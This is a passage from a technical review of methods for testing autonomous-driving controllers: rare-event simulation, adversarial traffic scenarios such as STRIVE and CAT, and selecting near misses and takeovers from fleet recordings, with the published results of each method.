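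| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were close for the first three rules but seven times too high for the rarest. The cross-entropy method failed completely. For the rule about obstructing traffic, it generated more failures each round while its probability estimate fell, which suggests that it had concentrated its sampling on a few extremely unlikely failures.

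However, violations of the first three rules are common enough to estimate with plain simulation. For the rule about obstructing traffic, the settings imply about 50 levels with 25 partial reruns each, and roughly 1,600 runs in all. The reported spread of the splitting estimates was 3.4 × 10⁻³, almost as large as the true value, while plain simulation with 1,600 runs would have had a spread of about 1.5 × 10⁻³. If the copies had been independent, splitting would have had an error of about 15%, much lower than either, so the resemblance between copies probably removed most of its advantage.

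### Softer levels

Neural bridge sampling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, replaces hard levels, which discard a run that misses by a centimetre, with a gradual weighting. It multiplies the natural probability of a run by e^(−βd), where d is how far the run stayed from failure. With β at zero this is ordinary traffic, and raising β in each round increases the share of near misses. The algorithm also calculates which change in conditions would reduce d fastest and moves runs in that direction. A neural network transforms the conditions so that successive rounds overlap more, which makes the comparison between them more precise.

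Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the test. Taking square roots of their squared errors gives these typical relative errors over ten trials:

| System | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First rocket | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
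| Second rocket | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing controller | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing controller | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rockets, which use conventional control software, have to land on a pad in gusty wind. Small misses are a natural intermediate step towards larger ones, and splitting worked well. In the hill test, a network drives an underpowered car up a slope. Other researchers had proved that the network succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it then failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures lie in a thin, strongly curved region of starting conditions. Small changes to a run easily move it out of this region, and splitting did worse than plain simulation.

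The two racing controllers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, with similar spreads. But the one averaging 903 was more than twice as likely to score below 150, which counted as a failure. Plain simulation with the same budget could not distinguish the two at such low scores.

### Weaker controllers as stepping stones

Some simulators show only whether a robot fell and give no useful measure of how close the other runs came to falling. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used failures of weaker controllers instead of near misses. These controllers were earlier versions of the final one, saved during training, and such versions fail much more often. If they fail in similar situations, their failures indicate where the final version is most likely to fail.

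The researchers trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x. They then drew starting conditions from the usual distribution and kept each with probability √f(x), so that risky starts became more common. Keeping starts in proportion to f(x) would be less efficient, because the outcome also depends on chance during the run. A start with a 1% risk of failure should be kept ten times as often as one with a 0.01% risk, rather than a hundred times. Likelihood-ratio weights correct the estimate, so a poor prediction makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

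One test used a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. Estimating that rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 without it. For a simulated racing car, the numbers were 750 and 11,000. Finding a single failure showed much larger savings, with a median of 3,100 times fewer runs for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car.

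This method would fail if the controller had stopped making its early mistakes and started making new ones, because the predictor would direct testing to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain simulation and relying on its results if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of simulation.

### Changing only the critical moments

Likelihood ratios become unstable in long runs. If other drivers' behaviour is random at every time step, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. With a ratio of 0.8 at each step, a run of 20 steps has a weight of about 0.01, and a run of 200 steps has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A few runs with unusually large weights then determine the estimate.

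*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng and colleagues, addresses this problem by leaving most of the run unchanged. The surrounding cars behave like ordinary traffic until a critical moment, such as when one of them could cut in front of the tested car. A trained network changes the odds of a dangerous manoeuvre only at those moments. The ratio is 1 at every ordinary step, so a run with three altered steps at a ratio of 0.8 each has a weight of 0.51 however long it lasts.

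Feng and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning. They removed the uneventful states from the training data and connected the critical ones, so that ordinary driving did not outweigh the rare events. The same editing can help train the controller itself. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated surrounding traffic, and estimated its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have.

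### Estimates that are too low

The worst error in importance sampling is missing a group of failures, because the result can still look precise. In the braking example, suppose the controller also crashes on one in 100,000 trips without hard braking. The true failure probability is then 2 in 100,000. The simulation contains only 50,000 runs without hard braking, so there is a 61% chance that none of them crashes. The developers would then report 1 in 100,000 with an error of 14%. If one of those runs crashes, its weight of 1.98 triples the estimate.

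Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen systematically when failures lie in two separate regions and the proposal covers only one. In their numerical example, a simple version of the cross-entropy method underestimated the true failure probability by about 50%, while its apparent error was mostly below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%, because copies of runs near one region seldom reach the other.

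Repeating an estimate may not reveal that it misses a kind of failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, tested a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right. With one proposal, their method usually found only one side. Over ten repetitions, its estimates averaged 51% below the truth, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. With two proposals, each specialised in one side, and the average estimate was 4% too low. But developers of a driving system don't know how many kinds of failure there are, and adding a second proposal doesn't always help. In another version of the test, the cross-entropy method's estimate was 51% too low with one proposal and 62% too low with two.

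The motorway results of O'Kelly and colleagues may show a mild form of this. Across two controllers and four TTC thresholds for each, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one in seven of eight comparisons. This is only weak evidence, because most of the differences are within the expected error and results at different thresholds for the same controller come from the same runs.

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper limit on the failure probability instead of an estimate. Their method treats every condition as a failure unless the simulations rule it out. It assumes that more extreme conditions are never safer. For instance, if the controller copes with a leading car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it must also cope with one that brakes at 3. The assumption seems reasonable for a simple rule-based controller such as the one they tested, but a neural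 network might react to hard braking and ignore gentle braking, which would make the limit invalid.

Using a margin can also lead the search away from most of the real failures. The undetected white lorry is a problem for splitting, as it is for extreme value theory, because no near misses lead up to the crash. Suppose that such lorries cause ten crashes per million runs, and that gradual misjudgements of distance cause one. With 1,000 runs at the first level, there is a 99% chance that none contains a lorry crash. Splitting would then select the runs with small clearances, which lead only to the gradual crashes, and estimate one crash per million runs instead of eleven.

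Margins that don't vary are another obstacle. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that for their rarest violation, some settings often left every remaining run with the same robustness score. The algorithm then can't select the closest runs and stops, which at least makes the failure visible to the developers.

Developers can partly check a method by using it on a less rare event, such as passing within 40 centimetres, and comparing the result with plain simulation. This can reveal faulty weights or a badly chosen proposal distribution, but not failures that occur without near misses, so some plain runs and separate searches for failures are still worthwhile.

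### Whether simulated near misses are realistic

All of these methods estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. If the simulated drivers brake hard twice as often as real ones, the estimated failure probability may be twice as high as it should be, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Small errors also multiply across levels. If 10% of runs should pass each of six levels, but 12% do because simulated drivers leave slightly smaller gaps, the estimate is about three times as high as it should be.

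*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to get these frequencies right. Its simulator, NeuralNDE, reproduces a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. A network trained on recorded traffic models how vehicles respond to each other. The training data for such networks contains almost no dangerous driving, and vehicles controlled by these networks alone crash far too often.

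NeuralNDE therefore checks each predicted movement for a possible collision. A second network usually replaces a dangerous movement with a safe one, but NeuralNDE sometimes lets the dangerous movement go ahead. The researchers set the probability of letting it go ahead so that simulated crashes matched real ones in frequency and type.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, because the researchers had tuned it to real crashes. The near misses are a better test, provided the researchers didn't tune the simulator to them as well. The simulated distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart closely matched the recorded ones, as did the post-encroachment times.

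The comparison covers human drivers at one roundabout. Yan and colleagues point out that people may drive differently around an automated car, and recordings of ordinary traffic can't show how. A simulator for testing such a car may therefore need data from roads where automated cars already drive.

Recorded near misses can also replace part of the simulation. In the example with six levels, one trip in 1,000 reaches the third level, coming within 80 centimetres of another road user. A fleet that has logged 100,000 trips has about 100 such cases, enough to estimate the probability of reaching that level with an error of about 10%. The developers then need the simulator only for the steps from 80 centimetres to contact, although these are the steps with the fewest real cases to check it against.

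## Generating close calls with adversarial scenarios

Developers who need dangerous situations only for testing or training can let a search algorithm control the other road users. They run the controller, measure how close it came to failure, and adjust the other road users' behaviour to bring it closer next time. The result is called an adversarial scenario, and the road users under the algorithm's control are called attackers. Unlike rare-event simulation, which estimates a probability, this method doesn't need to track how likely each dangerous run is.

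### Crashes, avoidable crashes and near misses

The search can aim for a collision, an avoidable collision or a near miss. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. The controller brakes at once, but only at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in 6.25 metres. The search chooses how far ahead the pedestrian steps out:

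| Distance | With this controller | With full braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Hits at 8.4 m/s | Hits at 7.2 m/s | Unavoidable collision |
| 8 m | Hits at 4.5 m/s | Stops 1.75 m short | Avoidable collision |
| 10.3 m | Stops 0.3 m short | Stops 4.05 m short | Near miss |

If the objective is only to cause a collision, a crash at 3 metres counts as much as one at 8, and 3 metres is more reliable because it causes a crash whatever the controller does. The drift towards unavoidable crashes also gets stronger as the controller improves. Once the controller has learned to brake fully, crashes happen only at distances below 6.25 metres, where no driver could stop in time.

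A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns little from the crash at 3 metres. If the reward depends only on whether the car crashed, every level of braking receives the same penalty. Penalising impact speed would at least favour harder braking. The controller could also learn to approach pedestrians at 5 metres per second, from which it can stop in about 1.6 metres. That may be sensible outside a school, but a controller that constantly faces this scenario in training may learn to drive that slowly past every pedestrian.

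An avoidable collision reveals a fault in the controller, but someone has to establish that it was avoidable. A near miss needs no such check because the controller did avoid the collision. However, a near miss doesn't necessarily reveal a fault, and a search for small gaps may return harmless ones, such as those between cars creeping along in a queue.

Rewarding an attacker for closeness can also teach it to crash. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes an attacker that drives ahead of the tested car and is rewarded with 1 divided by the time gap between them in seconds, capped at 100. The reward keeps rising until the gap is a hundredth of a second, so the attacker learns to cause collisions. A reward meant to produce near misses has to stop rising before contact.

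Researchers still often judge scenarios by how many collisions they cause. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses a language model to turn written descriptions of dangerous situations into simulator code, and reports collision rates 15% higher than those of earlier methods. The higher rate is an advantage only if the extra collisions were avoidable. Better evidence that the scenarios are useful is that, after training on some of them, controllers had at least 9% fewer collisions on others.

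### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system to look for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide. The method uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker, while the system under test stays fixed.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. A run without a collision lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. Each time step before the end of a run subtracted log(1 + M) points, where M measures how far the movements and sensor errors were from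 their expected values. The best-scoring run was therefore the collision that required the least unusual movements and sensor errors.

In two of the three test situations, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. In the third, the pedestrian walked almost as expected, but the driving software ignored anyone who had not yet reached the road, which left it very little time to respond. The remedy was to make it consider people beyond the kerb. In this small sample, the attack that exposed a fault in the software also needed the least unusual behaviour. With the better of the two search algorithms, its penalty was only 1.7 points, compared with 62 and 52 for the other two.

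Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) show in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* how severe the drift can be. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search returned 25 failures, and in every one the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian moved up to it.

One of the two remedies they tried counts a collision only if the car broke a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen share of the run. The rules specify a safe distance and a proper response when the distance becomes too small. With the paper's settings, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second must stay at least about 9 metres from a stationary obstacle. In most of the collisions found this way in a test with one pedestrian, the car had broken the rules for over a quarter of the run.

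The other remedy rewards failures that differ from those already found. In the two-car test, 4 of the 25 failures were now encounters with a pedestrian in which the leading car was at fault, and 6 were between the two cars. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

Some crashes are avoidable even by a driver who is not to blame. A driver who has a green light is not at fault if another car runs the red, but may still be able to brake in time. A filter based on blame would discard this scenario, although it is useful for training. Lee also presents a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures of one system that don't occur in another. If the other system gets through the same situation, the crash was avoidable, whoever was to blame. The comparison can't reveal weaknesses that both systems share.

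### Looking for a way out

In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) check directly whether a collision is avoidable. Their method, STRIVE, starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic, leaves the first two unchanged and alters the other six.

STRIVE moves vehicles using a neural network trained on real traffic, because moving them freely would produce strange traffic. The network turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a path and estimates how typical each list is. These lists form the network's latent space. An optimiser adjusts the numbers to bring other vehicles closer to the tested car, concentrating on whichever is nearest to hitting it, and is penalised for untypical traffic.

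If a scenario generated by STRIVE causes a collision, a second optimisation keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path on which the tested car avoids them all. STRIVE discards the scenario if no such path is found.

Rempe and colleagues tested a planner built from hand-written rules. It collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of those collisions. About 24% of the scenes therefore produced a crash known to be avoidable. In a comparison on recorded drives, a simpler method that controlled one attacker without the traffic network produced fewer avoidable crashes (73.4%, compared with 83.5% for STRIVE). Its attackers also accelerated about twice as hard.

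To check whether a crash was avoidable, STRIVE's optimiser uses every vehicle's movements over the next six seconds, whereas a driver sees them only as they happen. STRIVE would therefore keep a scenario in which the only escape was to start braking before the other car showed any sign of swerving, although no reasonable driver would have escaped. It may also discard avoidable crashes, because the optimiser can fail to find an escape path that exists.

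Rempe and colleagues then used the scenarios to tune the planner's settings. Tuning on them along with ordinary scenes reduced the collision rate in dangerous test scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary ones from 4.6% to 6.0%. Giving the planner separate settings for dangerous situations, and a network to decide when to use them, kept the collision rate at 4.6% in ordinary scenes and lowered it to 54.3% in dangerous ones. Many of the remaining crashes happened because the planner couldn't change lanes. Tuning can't prevent a crash that the car could avoid only with a maneuver its planner can't perform.

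### Attacks that keep up with the controller

A fixed set of scenarios becomes less useful as the controller learns to handle it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, generate a new attack for each training episode, based on how the controller has recently driven. CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, takes a recorded nine-second scene and uses a forecasting network to propose 32 paths for one other vehicle, each with a probability. It then compares each path with the controller's last five runs in that scene:

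score = P(path) × sum over runs of [P(run) × c].

Here c is 0 if the path and the run never touch, and 0.99ᵏ if they first touch at time step k. If the five runs are equally likely and we ignore the time factor, a path with a 10% probability that hits one run scores 0.02, and a path with a 4% probability that hits four runs scores 0.032. CAT therefore chooses the second path, although it is less likely in real traffic.

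Generating an attack takes about 3 seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE in the same test, which makes it practical to do during training. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on 400 scenes and tested them on another 100:

| Training scenes | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
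| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The recorded traffic is the fairer test, because CAT generated the attacks in the other test as well as those used in training. In recorded traffic, training with CAT cut crashes by a third without reducing how much of its route the controller completed. Training with hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but it made the controller drive much more timidly.

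CAT's score rewards likely paths but doesn't measure whether the tested car could avoid a collision, so the remaining 28.2% may include unavoidable crashes. The attacker also follows its chosen path to the end, even if the tested car reacts and a human driver in the attacker's place would brake.

### Rewarding near misses directly

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, give their attackers a reward for getting close and in the way without hitting hard. They borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that learners benefit from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. At each step, the attackers' reward includes:

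- a penalty of 1.5 × d, where d is the smallest distance to the tested car
- 10 points for each video frame in which an attacker obstructs the tested car
- a bonus of 10 × (1 − d/5) if the distance is smaller than at any earlier step
- a penalty of 0.01 × J, where J is the largest impulse (mass times change in speed) in a collision.

Smaller penalties for turning and for deviating from a target speed keep the attackers' driving fairly normal. The tested car loses 40 points for a collision and also loses points for leaving its target speed or direction. Training alternates between the attackers and the tested car's controller, with one staying fixed while the other learns.

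The penalty for impulse discourages violent collisions more than gentle ones. If the impulse J is measured in newton-seconds, an attacker loses 7.5 points for a bump that changes the speed of a 1,500-kilogram car by half a metre per second, which is less than it earns from a single frame of obstruction. Collisions tend to end runs early, so the attackers also lose later rewards. But the reward itself doesn't rule out contact, and a gentle bump is still a failure if vehicles are required not to touch.

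Obstruction is also an imperfect measure of danger. Three slow cars can earn a lot of reward by boxing in the tested car, even if they leave it plenty of time to brake. In one illustrated run, attackers block the car from three directions.

The experiments ran on one straight stretch of road in the simulator CARLA, and the main comparison used three attackers. As the attackers trained, they caused more collisions with a fixed, pre-trained controller. Controllers with more training collided less often when they faced attackers from the fifteenth and final round. Collision impulses stayed low during training, while obstruction rose and then stayed fairly high.

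These results don't establish that the attackers mostly produced near misses. Yang and colleagues report no minimum clearances or times to collision, and many gentle bumps could also produce low impulses. They also don't compare their attackers with otherwise identical ones trained to crash, so the benefit of the near-miss terms is unknown. The controller might have improved only against the attackers it trained with. Tests with pedestrians, junctions and unfamiliar attackers would be harder.

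GA2AD, a system published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, is also designed to keep attacks at a useful strength. Liu, Ci and Xu (2026) describe its three parts in *HIT Team Led by Prof. Yusheng Ci and Prof. Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress*, an announcement from the Harbin Institute of Technology. A risk field estimates the danger from individual vehicles and from the surroundings as a whole, a function keeps the attackers' aggression within a suitable range, and a switching module changes the difficulty as the controller improves.

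In simulation, controllers trained with GA2AD had 69% fewer collisions in normal tests and 55% fewer in adversarial ones. Their average speeds were only slightly lower, so they probably didn't become safer just by slowing down. However, a 69% reduction could mean that the collision rate fell from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%, which are very different levels of safety.

The team also drove a real car on a test track in Heihe, in north-eastern China, while feeding virtual traffic into its perception system. The share of scenarios with a time to collision below 2 seconds rose from 0.60% to 34.97%. This 58-fold increase shows how much more dangerous the virtual traffic became, but doesn't measure how well the car coped with it. Among the controllers tested, one trained with GA2AD had the fewest near-collisions and the highest number of evasive manoeuvres. This is encouraging because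 a controller that reacts earlier should have fewer near-collisions.

### Whether people behave like this

The usual objection to generated attackers is that they pursue the tested car, while real drivers nearly always try to avoid a crash. For *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected relevant data from about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. They removed videos with poor images, too little footage of the lead-up, or an unavoidable collision. From the 144 crashes that remained, they extracted the paths of 385 road users and labelled 403 manoeuvres by whether they made the situation safer or more dangerous.

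People made the situation safer in 58% of the cases, mostly by braking or swerving. In another 21%, the road user made it worse by doing nothing. An attacker that carries on into a collision therefore behaves as some people do, but one that keeps adjusting its path to hit the tested car is much harder to defend as realistic.

One way to keep adversarial scenarios realistic is to penalise behaviour that is unlikely in real traffic, as adaptive stress testing, STRIVE and CAT all do. Koren and colleagues used a very simple pedestrian model, in which the average pedestrian holds a steady course regardless of the approaching car. STRIVE's network learned from much richer data, but the data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it difficult for any vehicle to hit the tested car. Rempe and colleagues therefore almost removed the penalty for the vehicle likely to hit it. That vehicle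 still had to move as a real car can, but the model of human behaviour constrained it least, even though it was the vehicle whose realism was most in doubt.

Stoler and colleagues use their crash data to choose more realistic attacks. Their method, Real-world Crash Grounding, trains a network to represent similar driving behaviour by similar numbers, first on ordinary traffic and then on the crashes. From 32 possible paths for an attacker, it keeps the 6 that come closest to the controller's earlier runs, and picks the one most similar to recorded unsafe behaviour. They added this selection step to CAT and to SEAL, a related method whose attackers can react during a run. Averaged over seven kinds of test, the controllers' results were:

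| Training | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash grounding | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash grounding | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.2% is relative and amounts to three or four percentage points. Crash rates hardly changed. Most of the gain came from controllers leaving the road less often, which suggests that they had learned from the harsher attacks to swerve too much. Training with CAT alone reduced crashes by more than ten percentage points compared with training without attacks, but it increased road departures by almost as much, so the success rate barely improved.

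The new attacks were also milder than those from SEAL alone. They produced more near misses and glancing collisions, and controllers got through 39% of the scenarios instead of 33%. This fits the view that controllers learn more from near misses than from unavoidable crashes, but realism and difficulty changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Results also varied between training runs, and even the best controller completed only 55.5% of ordinary test scenes. A stronger controller might benefit less or need harsher attacks.

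CAT's good results in its own tests are hard to reconcile with its weak results here because the controllers and scoring differ. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that standardised benchmarks are still insufficient.

Starting from known kinds of accident can also make attacks more plausible. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has a language model propose a threat after consulting traffic regulations and descriptions of real situations that led to crashes. The method then coordinates the surrounding traffic to make the threat harder to escape. This coordination may undo some of the realism gained in the first step. Zhang and colleagues use only one attacker in CAT because most accidents involve two road users.

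How realistic a scenario must be depends on its purpose. In a test, an improbable attack can expose a real fault. If software ignores pedestrians until they step off the kerb, engineers should fix that even if the scenario that revealed it was strange. To judge how urgent the fix is, they need to know how often such situations occur. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* inserts adversarial events into ordinary traffic and gives each run a likelihood-ratio weight, as in importance sampling, so developers can use the same runs to find faults and estimate failure probabilities.

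A controller that meets an attacker in every training episode may learn to expect one at every junction. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods in which an adversary disturbs the controller continuously, since real danger is sparse. It proposes concentrating adversarial training on the critical moments. Mixing in ordinary traffic is a simpler safeguard, though it wasn't enough for STRIVE's planner.

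## Recording and selecting close calls from real operation

Close calls recorded on real roads avoid the main objection to adversarial scenarios, because the people in them really did behave that way. But developers can't produce more of them on demand, and have to decide quickly which recordings to save. If each car's sensors generate a gigabyte per second, a million kilometres at an average of 40 kilometres per hour, or 25,000 hours of driving, generates 90 million gigabytes. To avoid storing all of it, a car can hold the latest minute or so in a temporary buffer and overwrite it unless a trigger, such as "braking exceeded 4 metres per second squared", saves it.

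### What a record should contain

A record needs to begin several seconds before the moment of closest approach, since the mistake usually comes earlier. In *DTCCL*, a study of retraining self-driving buses, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) particularly value the frames before a safety driver takes over, because emergency manoeuvres may distort the later ones. The seconds afterwards are still useful for seeing whether the vehicle recovered or caused a second danger, for example by stopping across a junction.

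| Content | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Camera, radar and lidar data | Whether the hazard was visible |
| Detected objects and their predicted paths | Whether the controller noticed the hazard and understood it |
| The controller's planned path | What it was about to do |
| Who braked or steered, and when | Who prevented the crash |
| Software version, road and weather | Which controller was driving, and in what conditions |
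| Distance or hours driven | How often such events happen |

The planned path can distinguish close calls that look identical from outside. Suppose two cars each stop half a metre from a pedestrian. If the first had planned to stop there, while the second had planned to drive on and was stopped by a separate emergency braking system, only the second car's controller needs correcting.

The last row, exposure, has to cover uneventful trips too. If one software version has 40 close calls in 400,000 kilometres and the next has 30 in 100,000, the newer version has fewer close calls but three times as many per kilometre. Similarly, a finding that 30% of close calls happened in rain means little without knowing how much of the driving happened in rain. Logging a few numbers for every trip is easy, and a small random sample of ordinary driving provides the rest of the data for comparison.

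### Triggers and false alarms

Hard braking is a simple trigger for recording, but it misses every close call in which nobody reacted. Time to collision (TTC) finds only some of those. Companies therefore combine methods. The employees interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues change the triggers on their cars remotely when they need recordings of a particular situation, such as vehicles overtaking in tunnels. They also use bug reports, search labelled archives and read safety drivers' comments, such as "uncomfortable side swerve".

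Developers can also run two separately trained networks on the same sensor data and save the moments when their outputs disagree. This method doesn't require a definition of danger, but it selects cases that are hard for the networks, and those cases may be harmless. For example, the networks might disagree about which of two empty lanes to use. The method also misses dangerous moments when both networks make the same mistake, such as failing to detect a lorry ahead.

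Even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms when close calls are rare. Suppose a million kilometres contain 100 real close calls. A trigger detects 90 of them but also fires falsely once per 1,000 kilometres, which adds 1,000 false records. Only 90 of the 1,090 records, about 8%, are real. If the next version of the controller has 10 real close calls over the same distance, the share drops below 1%, even though the trigger is as accurate as before.

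These false alarms can hide a large improvement. If real close calls fell from 100 to 50, the number of records would fall only from 1,090 to 1,045, and chance alone typically changes such a count by about 33.

A second check can remove most of the false records. It can run on the company's servers, where more computing power and data from after the event are available. If it keeps 90% of the real records and 2% of the false ones, 81 real and 20 false records remain, so about 80% are real. People could instead review all 1,090 clips. At three minutes each, that would take about 55 hours, which is manageable for one million kilometres but would need seven full-time reviewers if the fleet drove that far every day.

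The ten close calls that the trigger missed are a harder problem, because its records don't include them. Developers can estimate their number with a second trigger. If the second trigger finds 50 real close calls, and the first had also found 45 of those, the first seems to detect 90% of close calls, so the 90 it found would be out of a total of 100. This assumes that the triggers miss events independently. But if the car's software doesn't detect an obstacle, it will neither calculate a low TTC nor brake, so both triggers will miss the event and the estimated total will be too low.

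### Selecting by regret

Many driving systems predict the paths of other road users before planning their own. A large prediction error is an obvious trigger, but often an irrelevant one, as when the car wrongly expects a distant vehicle to change lanes. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, select scenes by regret instead, which measures how much better the car could have done. It is the reward R of the best action a, given how everyone else actually moved, minus the reward of the action taken:

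regret = max over actions of R(a) − R(action taken).

Rewards are hard to compare across scenes. In one example, a car wrongly expected a stopped truck to drive off, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction. The two actions had almost equal regret, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore give each candidate action a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its reward, and subtract the probability of the action taken from the highest probability. The collision then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

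The conversion lowers the regret of a bad action when there are more equally good alternatives, even though the mistake was easier to avoid. For example, if a bad action has a reward of 0 and the only good action has a reward of 2, taking the bad one has a regret of 0.76. With ten good actions, each with a reward of 2, the regret drops to 0.09 because they share the probability. This hardly mattered in the experiments, where the two versions of regret agreed on 19 of the 20 worst scenes. Prediction error had only 35% overlap with them.

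The researchers tested whether these scenes are good training data. They ran a driving system in 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds, set 20 aside for testing and used the others to fine-tune its prediction network. The cost of collisions afterwards, averaged over three training runs, was:

| Scenes used for fine-tuning | Cost in 3 high-regret test scenes | Cost in 17 low-regret test scenes |
|---|---|---|
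| None | 10.8 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.49 |

With 20 training scenes, choosing those with the highest regret nearly halved the collision cost compared with choosing at random. But training on all 76 scenes worked much better in the high-regret tests, so the reason to select scenes is to save training time or storage. Even the low-regret scenes improved results in those tests, probably because the network had learned from real traffic and any of the scenes taught it how simulated drivers behave.

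The evidence is thin because the main comparison uses only three test scenes. Fine-tuning on random scenes also reduced average regret in those three scenes as much as fine-tuning on high-regret scenes did, from 0.034 to 0.016.

Regret and closeness to failure select different events. A near miss may have zero regret if the car responded perfectly to somebody else's mistake, and a car that waits needlessly at an empty junction incurs regret without being in danger. If the reward penalises only contact, a near miss that the car escaped by luck also has zero regret. The regret calculation also keeps other road users on their recorded paths, although they might have moved differently if the car had.

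### Takeovers and what would have happened

When a safety driver takes over, nobody finds out what the controller would have done next. Statisticians call such data censored, as when a patient leaves a medical trial early. If the driver takes over 6 metres from a cyclist, the controller's smallest clearance would have been at most 6 metres, but the controller might have stopped the car 5 metres away or hit the cyclist.

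Suppose a fleet has 2 crashes and 100 takeovers in a million kilometres. Without safety drivers, those situations would have led to between 2 and 102 crashes. Counting the takeovers as successes makes the controller look safer than it is, and counting them as failures makes a company look worse for having cautious safety drivers. The usual statistical methods for censored data don't solve the problem, because they assume that observations end for reasons unrelated to the risk, whereas safety drivers take over because they expect danger.

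Developers can try to fill in the missing outcome by counterfactual re-simulation, in which they reconstruct the scene in a simulator and let the controller continue. In the bus study, the logging system recorded a takeover when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving were followed immediately by 20 of manual driving. Many of these takeovers were unrelated to planning faults, so Yang and colleagues replayed them all with the original planner and kept the 756 cases in which it consistently failed.

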